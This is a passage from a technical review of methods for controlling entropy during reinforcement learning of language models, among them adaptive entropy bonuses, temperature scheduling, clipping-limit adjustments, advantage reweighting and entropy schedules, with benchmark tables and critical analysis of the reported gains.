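| GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 | 46.0 | 66.0 |
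| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 45.3 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 45.6 | 68.6 | 48.4 | 72.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| GRPO with AER | 51.1 | 72.5 | 55.4 | 76.0 |

AER added 7.2 points of pass@1 over plain GRPO on the smaller model and 9.4 on the larger. Pass@32 is more informative about exploration, and on that measure plain GRPO left the 8B model slightly below its base model, whereas AER raised its score by 9.4 points. With 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, the 8B model solved 62.8% of problems with AER, 47.1% with plain GRPO and 50.3% before RL training.

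AER leads Clip-Cov, the method from Cui and colleagues that leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of the update, by only 1.0 point of pass@1 for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. Solving one more AIME problem on every attempt would raise the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points. On MATH500, by far the largest of the four benchmarks, Clip-Cov was ahead by about one point for both models. Zhang and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the benchmarks they report. This favours no particular method, but it makes every score depend more on luck. The safest conclusion is that AER and Clip-Cov perform about equally well and that both clearly beat plain GRPO.

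The search for good settings supports that reading. With the pivot at 0.2, Zhang and colleagues tried eight target fractions on the 8B model:

| Target as a fraction of initial entropy | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.3 |
| 0.3 | 54.2 |
| 0.4 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.8 |
| 0.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.8 | 54.9 |
| 1.0 | 54.1 |
| 1.2 | 53.1 |

Only the fraction of 0.4 beats Clip-Cov's 55.0. The differences between neighbouring values are too small and irregular to locate a best one, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that it lies near 0.4. A sixfold change in the target moved accuracy by 2.3 points, and even the worst setting, which aimed for more entropy than the model had at the start, beat plain GRPO by about 7 points. On these benchmarks, using a bonus with a target mattered much more than the target's exact level.

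Varying the pivot between 0 and 0.8 also had little effect. With the fraction at 0.4, average pass@1 stayed between 55.1% and 55.8% over that range, then fell to 53.5% at a pivot of 1. The best result came from a pivot of 0, for which a special case in the rule gives the bonus only to questions with no correct response. On this evidence, a bonus on questions that offer no reward signal does no harm and may be the most useful kind, at least when a controller limits its size.

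Zhang and colleagues also tested AER's parts separately on the 8B model. Plain GRPO averaged 46.0%, and a tuned fixed coefficient averaged 48.8%. Weighting questions by difficulty, without the entropy target, reached 53.7%. The entropy target and moving coefficient, without difficulty weighting, reached 53.5%. The full method reached 55.4%. Either half alone gives most of the gain over GRPO, so the feedback loop should not be credited with all of it.

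The version without difficulty weighting has the same scores on all four benchmarks as the version with a pivot of 1. Under the formula, however, a pivot of 1 still gives each question a coefficient proportional to its failure rate. If both rows come from the same run, the experiment never tested a uniform bonus under the controller, and difficulty weighting could contribute more or less than it appears to.

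Zhang and colleagues also compared AER with plain GRPO, but not with Clip-Cov, in shorter runs on other models, and AER again scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 25.7% to 33.0% on AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Base improved from 13.3% to 16.1% on MATH500, only 0.2 points better than with a higher clipping limit. It stayed below 1% on both AIME sets, where more varied attempts are of little use because the model almost never produces a correct one.

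### Delay, overshoot and step size

This kind of controller reacts late because it measures entropy on responses the model has already written and changes the coefficient by only one small step at a time, and the effect of each change appears only in later batches. While entropy is below the target, the coefficient keeps growing, so it is usually larger than necessary by the time entropy recovers.

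A toy calculation shows the effect. It assumes that rewards lower entropy by 0.004 nats per step and that a bonus raises it by 0.4 times the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.01 would balance the two. The target is 0.24 nats, and entropy starts at 0.26 with the coefficient at zero. Under AER's update with a step of 0.005, and with the same bonus on every question, entropy falls to 0.230 before the coefficient reaches 0.01. The coefficient then keeps rising to 0.030, three times the balancing value, and raises entropy to 0.262. After 18 steps both return to their starting values, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

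Changing the step size alone helps little. With a step of 0.0025, the controller reacts more slowly, so entropy dips to 0.226 before peaking at the same 0.262. A step of 0.010 limits the dip to 0.232 but raises the peak to 0.268. Adding Skywork's switch, which turns the bonus off above the target, helps much more. With the switch and a step of 0.005, entropy dips once to 0.230 and then stays between 0.238 and 0.246. Real training is noisier and less regular than this, and Zhang and colleagues report stable entropy under AER without the switch. But they don't compare step sizes, so it is unclear how much that stability depends on using 0.005.

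The risk of overshoot is greatest after entropy has collapsed, because the bonus then raises entropy very slowly. If each token has its own adjustable logit, a small step along the gradient of the bonus raises entropy about 1,500 times as fast for three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as for two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. A controller that starts late will therefore raise the coefficient for many steps with almost no visible result, and the coefficient will be far too high once entropy starts to respond, a problem control engineers call integral windup. The usual protection is an upper limit on the coefficient, which neither Skywork's rule nor AER's includes.

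These controllers are called "integral" because their coefficient is a running sum of earlier errors, or of the errors' signs in Skywork and AER. Proportional control instead sets the coefficient from the current error alone. It reacts at once but can leave a permanent gap. If the balancing coefficient is 0.01 and the controller sets the coefficient to 0.1 times the shortfall, entropy must settle 0.1 nats below the target, since a smaller shortfall would produce too weak a bonus. A running sum leaves no such gap because it keeps growing until the shortfall is gone.

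In *EntroPIC*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a proportional term to a running sum and use the result to adjust the weights of rewarded and punished tokens, rather than an entropy bonus. They prove that the proportional term alone brings entropy to the target when the samples come from the policy being trained. When training reuses samples from an older policy, the proportional term alone leaves a steady error, so the controller also needs the sum.

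Reusing samples also lengthens the delay. With four updates per batch, the model changes four times between entropy measurements, which may partly explain why Skywork's controller became unstable in that setting. The Skywork team instead suspect their entropy bonus, which covers the whole vocabulary and, when strong, can raise the probability of many tokens that make no sense in context. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* addresses that problem with AEnt, which computes the bonus over a smaller set of likely tokens.

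Even with better timing, Skywork's and AER's controllers could raise entropy by adding a bonus but could lower it only by withdrawing that bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues saw no need for an upper bound on entropy, because the policy with the highest reward in their setting is deterministic and training tends towards it. Training a language model does not always reduce entropy, however. In the runs by YSS and colleagues, entropy climbed as the reward collapsed. The bonus coefficient of such a controller would have dropped to zero and stayed there while entropy kept rising.

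## How can entropy be steered without an entropy bonus?

Entropy depends on how training treats common and rare tokens, so any setting that changes this treatment can replace a bonus. These settings include the sampling temperature, the limits of the clipping range, and the advantages and weights used in each update. Most of them can lower entropy as well as raise it.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature works fastest, because it changes the very next batch of samples without a training step. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, chose it because a fixed entropy bonus had left their model worse than plain GRPO. Their scheduler takes the average entropy of the first batch, $\mathcal H_0$, as its target. After each step it compares the current entropy $\mathcal H_t$ with that target and sets a new temperature:

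$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t\left(1+\frac{\tau_t\,\ln(\mathcal H_0/\mathcal H_t)}{\ln N+\ln\ln N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the vocabulary size. For $N=150{,}000$, the denominator is about 14.4. If entropy falls from 0.30 to 0.24 nats, a temperature of 1 rises to 1.0155.

The formula comes from a simplified picture of a confident model, in which one token's logit is $\Delta$ higher than the others, which are all equal. Entropy is then roughly proportional to $(\Delta/\tau)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. Multiplying entropy by a factor $\alpha$ close to 1 requires lowering $\Delta/\tau$ by about $\ln\alpha$, which means raising the temperature $\tau$ by a fraction $\tau\ln\alpha/\Delta$. Liao and colleagues replace $\Delta$ with $\ln N+\ln\ln N$ because computing $\Delta$ from the full matrix of logits takes a lot of memory.

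Under the derivation's assumptions, raising the temperature by 1.55% raises entropy by 25%, because it makes some 150,000 unlikely tokens more likely at once. In practice, the uncertainty is often among a few plausible tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same increase raises entropy by only about 1%. The scheduler can still reach its target, because each new temperature builds on the last and so the corrections add up, as in an integral controller. But it may need many more steps than the derivation implies.

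Raising the temperature flattens the sampling distribution but doesn't change the network, so any lasting benefit has to come from what the model learns from more varied samples. In the runs by Liao and colleagues, temperature rose during training while the entropy of the samples stayed level. The model's entropy at temperature 1 must therefore have dropped below its starting value, so a level entropy curve under such a scheduler doesn't rule out a collapse in the policy itself. The software must also use the sampling temperature when it computes probabilities for the update, because otherwise it trains one distribution on samples from another.

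The scheduler has an optional annealing phase, which lowers the target towards the end of training so that the model concentrates on what works. From step $t_a$ to the last step $t_{\max}$, the target follows half a cosine wave:

$$\mathcal H^\star_t=\mathcal H_0\left[\eta+\frac{1-\eta}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-t_a)}{t_{\max}-t_a}\right)\right]$$

Liao and colleagues started annealing 60% of the way through the run and set $\eta=0.9$, so the target fell by only a tenth. Training became unstable when $\eta$ was 0.8 or 0.85.

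They tested the scheduler separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with three runs per method. These are the average scores on four maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2 | 79.8 |
| GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus | 49.7 | 78.4 |
| GRPO with the scheduler | 51.4 | 81.8 |
| GRPO with the scheduler and annealing | 51.9 | 80.7 |

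All tests used temperature 1, so the 2-point gain in pass@16 reflects a change in the network and not just a higher sampling temperature. Annealing lost about half of that gain but raised pass@1 by 0.4 points. The comparison omits an adaptive entropy bonus, which would have been a stronger baseline than a fixed one.

The paper's headline result is larger, a gain of 5.3 points over GRPO in pass@1 on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model. That result also used a second technique that gives hard questions more rollouts. Without it, the gain was 2.3 points and pass@16 was the same as GRPO's.

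### The two clipping limits

The *DAPO* recipe raises only the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability, a change known as clip-higher. Under the usual limit, a rewarded token with probability 0.01 stops contributing gradient once its probability passes 0.012. The limit never restrains a token with probability 0.9, because its probability cannot reach 1.08. In the developers' runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

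The new limit lets the rare token's probability rise only to 0.0128 in one batch, but these increases compound because the limit resets with each batch. If ten batches in a row push the token to its limit, its probability ends at about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one.

In *DAPO*'s runs, clip-higher raised entropy and increased accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. The developers added clip-higher after a fix for overlong responses, so the 2-point gain measures only its effect when added to that fix. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher reduced entropy collapse. It describes an adaptive entropy bonus as more flexible, but says the bonus needs a carefully calibrated target.

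*DAPO* leaves the lower limit at 0.8, on the grounds that loosening it would let training push rare tokens to zero. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of both limits. Take a position where three tokens have probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.224 nats, and follow the rarest one:

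| Training pushes the 0.01 token | Entropy if clipping stops it | Entropy if it moves further |
|---|---|---|
| Up, after a correct response | 0.232 nats (at 0.012) | 0.264 nats (at 0.02) |
| Down, after a wrong response | 0.214 nats (at 0.008) | 0.183 nats (at 0.002) |

Clipping at the upper limit restricts increases in entropy, so entropy ends up lower than it would after an unclipped update. Clipping at the lower limit restricts decreases, so entropy ends up higher. The token with probability 0.95 seldom reaches either limit. Its probability can't grow by 20% because it would exceed 1, and a 20% fall would move 0.19 of probability to the other tokens, which together hold only 0.05.

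The proof by Park and colleagues requires one dominant token at each position, with a probability of roughly 0.987 or more for a vocabulary of 150,000. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 63% of positions had a token with a probability above 0.99 before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof covers most positions but does not cover the uncertain ones, where exploration matters most. Park and colleagues also trained a randomly initialised network, whose distributions are nearly flat, on random rewards. Its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 nats whichever limit they removed.

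Park and colleagues copied a model after its first update and gave the copies the same second update with neither clipping limit, one limit or both. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Equal limits therefore reduce entropy on balance, which fits the finding in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that entropy fell under coin-toss rewards when clipping was on. Xu and colleagues likewise found that, in their clip-higher run, tokens stopped at the upper limit would mostly have raised entropy, and those stopped at the lower limit would mostly have lowered it.

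When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit, entropy still fell in training with real rewards, so clipping is only part of the cause of collapse. For a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy per attempt barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit instead cut pass@32 to 50.2%. Each figure averages three runs. On MATH500, the runs without an upper limit varied widely (a standard deviation of 11 points), so removing the limit altogether looks risky.

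Clipping can serve as feedback control if the training software adjusts the upper clipping limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, in response to measured entropy. ADAPO, a method from Petrenko and colleagues, starts with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$. It multiplies the limit by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32, when entropy is below its initial value, and by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.20, when entropy is above it. The limit can go from 0.28 to its maximum in three steps and to its minimum in seven, so it can't cause the long overshoot that an unbounded bonus coefficient can. Entropy responds more slowly, because clipping affects only the few tokens that reach the limits. Clipping has no effect when training makes one update per batch, since the new and old probabilities are then identical.

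### Changing the advantage

REPO, the other method from Petrenko and colleagues, changes the advantage of each token according to how likely the token was:

$$A'=A-\beta\,\bigl(\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)+H_t\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. With $\beta=0.1$ and token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the most common token's advantage falls by 0.04 and the rarest token's rises by 0.15.

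The variant REPO-D uses this formula directly. Petrenko and colleagues prove that its expected gradient exactly equals that of an entropy bonus, so it is a bonus in another form. It takes less computation because it estimates the gradient from the sampled tokens alone, while an exact bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

REPO-R, the variant they tested most, scales the correction by the size of the advantage, so it multiplies positive advantages by $1-\zeta\log\pi$ and negative ones by $1+\zeta\log\pi$. At the largest permitted $\zeta$, 0.05, a token with probability 0.01 gets 23% more reward in a correct response and 23% less punishment in a wrong one. For a token with probability 0.9, the difference is half a per cent.

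At every iteration, the controller compares entropy with its initial value. It doubles $\zeta$ when entropy is too low and halves it when entropy is too high. Once $\zeta$ falls below 0.0001, it changes sign and REPO-R begins to lower entropy. $\zeta$ can rise from its starting value of 0.001 to the maximum in six iterations but takes nine to go from the maximum to a negative value, so entropy can still overshoot.

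Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-32B on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps, and separately on competition maths. They compared their methods with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and needs no clipping. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs. The entropy column compares each run's best AppWorld checkpoint with the starting model.

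| Method | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard | Entropy change on AppWorld | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67 | 46 | −57% | 51 |
| GRPO with an adaptive bonus | 71 | 49 | +27% | not tested |
| REPO-R | 73 | 54 | +7% | 49 |
| Clip-higher | 73 | 52 | +298% | 43 |
| ADAPO | 78 | 58 | +102% | 46 |
| RLOO | 77 | 61 | −36% | 53 |

REPO-R kept entropy closest to its target. ADAPO limited the runaway entropy of clip-higher but didn't bring it back to the starting level. It still scored higher than REPO-R. The adaptive bonus used the same kind of controller as REPO-R. It came within 2 points of REPO-R's score on the normal tasks and within 5 on the hard ones, where REPO-R's runs had a standard deviation of 6. REPO-R's clearest advantage over the bonus is therefore its lower memory use, since the bonus runs needed GPUs with more memory.

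RLOO lost over a third of its entropy and still had the best score on the hard tasks, which doesn't fit well with the view that steady entropy drives these gains. On AIME, GRPO beat all three entropy-preserving methods in the table. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen-3 models had already been heavily optimised for such problems, which would leave little to discover.

A second experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model supports them better. The model was trained first on maths and then on AppWorld, or in the opposite order. Models trained with GRPO in the first stage did poorly in the second, while those trained with REPO-R and clip-higher continued to learn.

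### Balancing the update

On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), from Xu and colleagues, has no target level. For every token in the batch, it estimates whether the coming update will raise or lower entropy, and by how much. Let $U$ be the sum of the estimated increases and $D$ the sum of the estimated decreases, both as positive numbers. OPEFO multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$, where

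$$\lambda=\frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

If $D=3$ and $U=1$, then $\lambda=0.5$. The increases grow to 1.5, the decreases shrink to 1.5, and the predicted change is zero.

OPEFO makes its correction within the same update, before entropy changes, but it cannot undo past errors. Its estimate is first-order and treats each token's logit as independent. If the estimate is slightly wrong in the same direction at every step, entropy will drift. Entropy will also stay too low in a model that starts with too little.

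Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six maths benchmarks. GRPO with eight updates per batch scored 45.5%, clip-higher 49.8% and OPEFO 52.4%. But OPEFO makes only one update per batch, and GRPO with one update and OPEFO's learning rate scored 50.1%, even though its entropy collapsed. Two thirds of OPEFO's lead over eight-update GRPO therefore came from a change that did not preserve entropy.

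The remaining 2.3 points are also hard to attribute. Xu and colleagues report that $\lambda$ averaged about 0.001 over training, so on average OPEFO multiplied updates by 1.001 or 0.999. Fixing $\lambda$ at that average gave 49.8%, no better than omitting $\lambda$. Either a few steps with much larger corrections matter a lot, or part of the gain is chance. OPEFO's entropy curve was still smoother than that of clip-higher, which oscillated.

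### A virtual temperature

Entropy may depend more on how training weights the sampled tokens than on how many rare tokens the batch contains. In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small extra reward term to GRPO and tested it in two ways. When they sampled at the normal temperature but weighted tokens as if they had come from a flatter distribution, entropy held steady. When they sampled from the flatter distribution, which produces more rare tokens, and reweighted the tokens to match the normal one, entropy collapsed.

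Their method, DCPO, keeps the first arrangement. It samples from the current policy and changes each token's advantage to

$$A'=A+\alpha\,\rho_t R,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi^{T}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $\alpha$ is a small constant, and $\pi^T$ is the policy at a virtual temperature $T$ that no sample ever uses. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $T=2$, the weights $\rho_t$ are 0.75, 1.40 and 1.98, so a rare token in a correct response earns more than a common one. If all responses were correct, the extra term would on average shift the logits in proportion to $\pi^T-\pi$, towards a flatter version of the policy. Unlike a change in sampling temperature, this alters the network itself.

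If measured entropy is below a threshold, DCPO uses a high virtual temperature for the next update to raise it. Otherwise, it uses a low one to reduce entropy. The temperature switches immediately, and the controller keeps no running sum that could cause overshoot, but entropy still takes some updates to respond. Reweighting also adds noise to the gradient, which Li and colleagues warn may accumulate and destabilize long runs.

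DCPO's average accuracy across seven benchmarks was higher than GRPO's by 3.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.8 on Qwen3-4B. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is a percentage of GRPO's gain over the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B trained with DCPO solved one or two more problems out of 30 than with GRPO on each of three competitions. Removing the weights $\rho_t$ made entropy collapse and lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 55.8% to 51.4%.

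The threshold mattered less than the weights over much of its range. Average accuracy on that model was 55.8% with a threshold of 0.25 nats, 55.3% at 0.50, 54.2% at 0.75 and 52.4% at 1.00, compared with 51.6% for GRPO.

An ordinary entropy bonus is the only entry below that requires the software to differentiate entropy itself:

| Setting | Main side effects | Gradient through entropy? |
|---|---|---|
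| Entropy bonus, for comparison | Can promote meaningless tokens; uses much memory | Yes |
| Sampling temperature | Can hide a collapse in the network itself | No |
| Higher upper clipping limit (clip-higher, ADAPO) | Entropy may run away; no effect with one update per batch | No |
| Tighter lower clipping limit | Slows the removal of bad rare tokens; no effect with one update per batch | No |
| Advantage (REPO) | Punishes rare mistakes less | No, though REPO-D estimates the same gradient from samples |
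| Update weights (OPEFO) | Entropy can drift, since there is no target | No, but needs an estimate of each token's effect |
| Virtual temperature (DCPO) | Adds noise to the gradient | No |

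## Should entropy stay level, fall or oscillate over a run?

Most of the controllers described so far, including AER and ADAPO, target one level of entropy throughout the run. A constant target keeps the policy able to learn until the last step, because a policy with almost no entropy can hardly change. However, the finished model still spreads its probability widely, so it will sample some unlikely tokens that spoil answers it could have got right.

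With a falling schedule, the model makes varied attempts early in the run and more consistent ones later. The rationale for oscillating schedules is that a policy that has settled on one kind of solution may need several chances to find a better one.

### Entropy as a second learning rate

One common schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, keeps the rate high for most of training and lowers it at the end, so that the model changes quickly at first and then settles. Entropy Scheduling, a 2026 method by Wang, Tissue and Wang, applies the same pattern to entropy, holding it steady and then gradually lowering it.

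The method grew out of conflicting findings that both keeping entropy stable and deliberately lowering it improve results. Wang, Tissue and Wang suspect that many training methods without answer keys, and even some with reversed rewards, work mainly because they lower entropy. They therefore ask when lowering it helps, and whether timing the reduction well could improve the final model.

Timing could reconcile the two findings. Lowering entropy brings quick gains but leaves the policy less able to learn further, so it does the least harm when little training remains. A hypothetical 400-step run might hold entropy at 0.4 nats for 300 steps, then lower it to 0.1 over the last 100. Liao and colleagues saw a small trade-off of this kind when they added an annealing phase to their temperature scheduler, which raised pass@1 but lowered pass@16. An engineer can also extend a plateau if the model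 is still improving, whereas a decline spread over the whole run requires choosing the run's length at the start.

### Clipping limits that depend on the token

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, wanted entropy to rise in some parts of the run and fall in others. Their control setting is the clipping range, but they let both limits vary with $p$, the token's probability under the policy being updated:

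$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}}(p)=0.5-0.25\,p,\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}(p)=0.3-0.13\,p$$

The upper limit lets rare tokens in correct responses gain more probability, which raises entropy. A rewarded token with probability 0.01 can reach 0.0150 in one batch, compared with 0.0120 under the usual limit and 0.0128 under clip-higher. The lower limit lets rare tokens in wrong responses lose more probability, which lowers entropy. A punished token with probability 0.01 can fall to 0.0070 instead of 0.0080.

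Both limits are tighter for common tokens. Chen and colleagues tighten the upper limit to stop dominant tokens from becoming even more probable. They tighten the lower limit because they are concerned that the probability a penalized token loses goes to other tokens, which may be just as wrong, and a common token has a lot of probability to lose.

With these numbers, however, the limits tighten only slightly. The upper limit never goes below 0.25, so it is always looser than the usual 0.2. It is stricter than clip-higher's 0.28 only for tokens whose updated probability exceeds 0.88, which seldom reach the upper limit. The lower limit is stricter than 0.2 only above a probability of 0.77. The new limits probably work as a stronger clip-higher and a looser lower limit, with both effects concentrated on low-probability tokens.

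Chen and colleagues tested the theory behind the limits by separately rewarding and punishing tokens with probabilities above 0.7 and below 0.3. Entropy moved in the expected direction in all four cases. Their rule for predicting whether a single update raises or lowers entropy compares the token's probability with $e^{-H}$, the threshold derived earlier, and leaves out a correction for the rest of the vocabulary. The rule gave the same sign as the full expression for 91.7% of the updates they sampled.

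### Two schedules that follow the step count

The first schedule makes entropy rise and then fall. It starts with the loose upper limit and tightens it to 0.2 by the middle of the run, then gradually loosens the lower limit. The second schedule lets entropy fall, rise and fall again. It starts with the usual limits, so entropy declines as it would under GRPO, while the upper limit slowly loosens and eventually reverses the decline. From the middle of the run the lower limit loosens too. For a token with probability 0.01, the limits are as follows:

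| Point in the run | Rise then fall: upper | Rise then fall: lower | Fall, rise, fall: upper | Fall, rise, fall: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One quarter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Halfway | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Three quarters | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| End | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The rise-then-fall schedule sets the loosest limits at the start, when rewards usually push entropy down hardest. Both schedules set the limits based only on how far the run has progressed, without measuring entropy, and the shape of the entropy curve depends on how the model responds to the changing limits.

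### A switch with two thresholds

The third schedule, oscillatory decay, does measure entropy. It has a fixed floor and a falling ceiling, both based on the initial entropy $\mathcal H_0$. At step $k$ of a run of $T$ steps they are

$$\tau_{\text{low}}=0.2\,\mathcal H_0,\qquad \tau_{\text{high}}(k)=0.2\,\mathcal H_0+0.8\,\mathcal H_0\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)$$

The software switches between two states. In the raising state, it uses the loose upper limit and the usual lower limit. In the lowering state, it uses the usual upper limit and the loose lower limit. It switches to raising when entropy reaches the floor and to lowering when entropy exceeds the ceiling. Between the two thresholds, it stays in its current state.

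In a 400-step run with an initial entropy of 0.50 nats, the floor is 0.10. The run begins in the lowering state. If entropy reaches the floor at step 80, the software switches to raising it until it passes the ceiling, which has fallen to 0.34 by step 160. The software then lowers entropy until it reaches the floor again. Each peak is lower than the one before because the ceiling keeps falling. If the second climb ends at step 300, for example, it ends at 0.20.

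The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching, because entropy has to cross all of it before the state changes again. With a single threshold at 0.10 nats, successive batch readings of 0.101, 0.099 and 0.102 would change the state each time, even though the differences might be only sampling noise. The gap gives less protection as the ceiling falls, and in the last ten steps of the example it is 0.01 nats or less. However, the falling ceiling also ends the raising phase even if entropy stops climbing partway.

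Chen and colleagues' formula and sample code start a run differently. The code uses the usual limits on both sides until entropy first crosses a threshold, whereas the formula starts in the lowering state. After the first crossing, the two behave the same way.

### Large gains on one model, small ones on another

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems for 400 steps, and Microsoft's Phi-4-14B for 200. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct, with averages over six maths benchmarks calculated from their scores.

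| Method | Math-7B, AIME 2024 | Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Phi-4-14B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.4 | 51.4 | 15.9 | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 21.6 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 46.5 | not tested |
| Clip-higher | 30.5 | 53.6 | 16.5 | 47.8 | not tested |
| Rise then fall | 33.1 | 56.1 | 17.0 | 47.4 | 56.4 |
| Fall, rise, fall | 31.5 | 53.9 | 16.9 | 47.9 | 55.3 |
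| Oscillatory decay | 31.1 | 55.1 | 16.9 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rise-then-fall schedule raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 8.7 points, or between two and three more of the 30 problems on a typical attempt. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points, a third of a problem, and its average was slightly below clip-higher's. The best schedule also varies by model. Oscillatory decay was the best of the three schedules on Qwen2.5-7B but the worst on Phi-4-14B.

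Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the best schedule depends on the model and the run. They recommend rise-then-fall for models that have already learned from worked examples, fall–rise–fall for base models or models with high entropy, and oscillation for long runs or runs that may get stuck. They drew these rules from the same scores they use them to explain, and the rules fit only loosely, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their example for rise-then-fall, is itself a base model. Differences of a point or less could also be due to chance.

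Another of their experiments suggests how much such chance effects, or minor design choices, might change the results. They replaced the straight-line formula for the clipping limits with an exponential curve that had the same end points. The rise-then-fall average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 56.1% to 53.9%, losing nearly all of its lead over clip-higher. The same change lowered the average for oscillatory decay by 0.6 points.

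The scheduled runs fit the argument for early exploration. Their training reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was low at first and later overtook that of GRPO and clip-higher. After 120 steps, pass@1 was similar for all methods, but the scheduled runs had higher pass@k.

Gains outside maths were uneven. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 15.8% with GRPO and between 22.1% and 24.8% with the schedules. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only the rise-then-fall schedule beat GRPO, scoring 38.4% against 37.2%.

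Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the first phase in the two-phase schedules. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 200 steps and gave the first phase 30%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the run. Validation accuracy was best at 50%. With 30% or 40%, entropy began to decline before reaching a high enough peak. With 60%, it climbed higher but then fell too fast in the remaining steps. This is a useful check on one model, but a longer run might favour a different split, because the time a model needs to raise its entropy may not grow in proportion to the run's length.

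None of these experiments holds entropy level while using the new clipping limits, so they can't separate the benefit of varying entropy over a run from the benefit of letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more. An oscillating entropy curve also doesn't prove that exploration is healthy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes a pattern that occurs without any schedule when models learn to act as agents over several turns. After an initial decline, entropy repeatedly shoots up and subsides, often while rewards stagnate or fall and outputs degenerate. Under oscillatory decay, by contrast, reaching the entropy ceiling triggers a correction, and the swings should shrink.

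### Entrocraft: drawing the curve first

Comparing schedules fairly requires a method that can make entropy follow any chosen curve. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li et al.) introduces one, called Entrocraft. It selects which responses are used in the update and leaves the training objective unchanged.

In Entrocraft, the user sets a range of acceptable entropy for each point in the run. The model trains on all responses while the batch's entropy is within that range. If entropy is too low, Entrocraft discards every response with a positive advantage, since rewarding these usually lowers entropy further. If entropy is too high, it discards every response with a negative advantage. For example, if two of eight responses are correct and entropy is too low, the model learns only from the six wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that the filter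 moves entropy to its target within a few steps.

They used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO under three entropy schedules. One held a constant target of 0.5 nats. The other two started with a range of 0.6 to 0.7 and ended with 0.1 to 0.2, one declining linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The constant schedule became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, when entropy fluctuated sharply and performance dropped. Both declining schedules stayed stable and were still improving after 400,000 samples, with the linear one slightly ahead.

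Li and colleagues attribute the instability to a shortage of wrong answers. As the model improves, the steps that raise entropy rely on fewer responses. If seven of eight responses are correct, the filter keeps only the wrong one, which has an advantage of −2.65. The loss averages over the remaining responses, so this one gets the question's full weight instead of an eighth. A declining entropy target requires fewer of these steps late in the run, when they are noisiest.

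The experiment is good evidence against holding entropy at 0.5 nats with this filter, but weaker evidence against level schedules in general. Halfway through the run, the linear schedule's target was already 0.35 to 0.45 nats, below the constant target, and it ended far lower. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that an overly high constant target was unstable. The declining schedules may therefore have done better because their entropy was low late in training, not because it declined. A run held at about 0.2 nats from the start would help distinguish these explanations, but the three-way comparison didn't include one. The shortage of wrong answers is also specific to the filter, and AER's constant target worked well with an entropy bonus.

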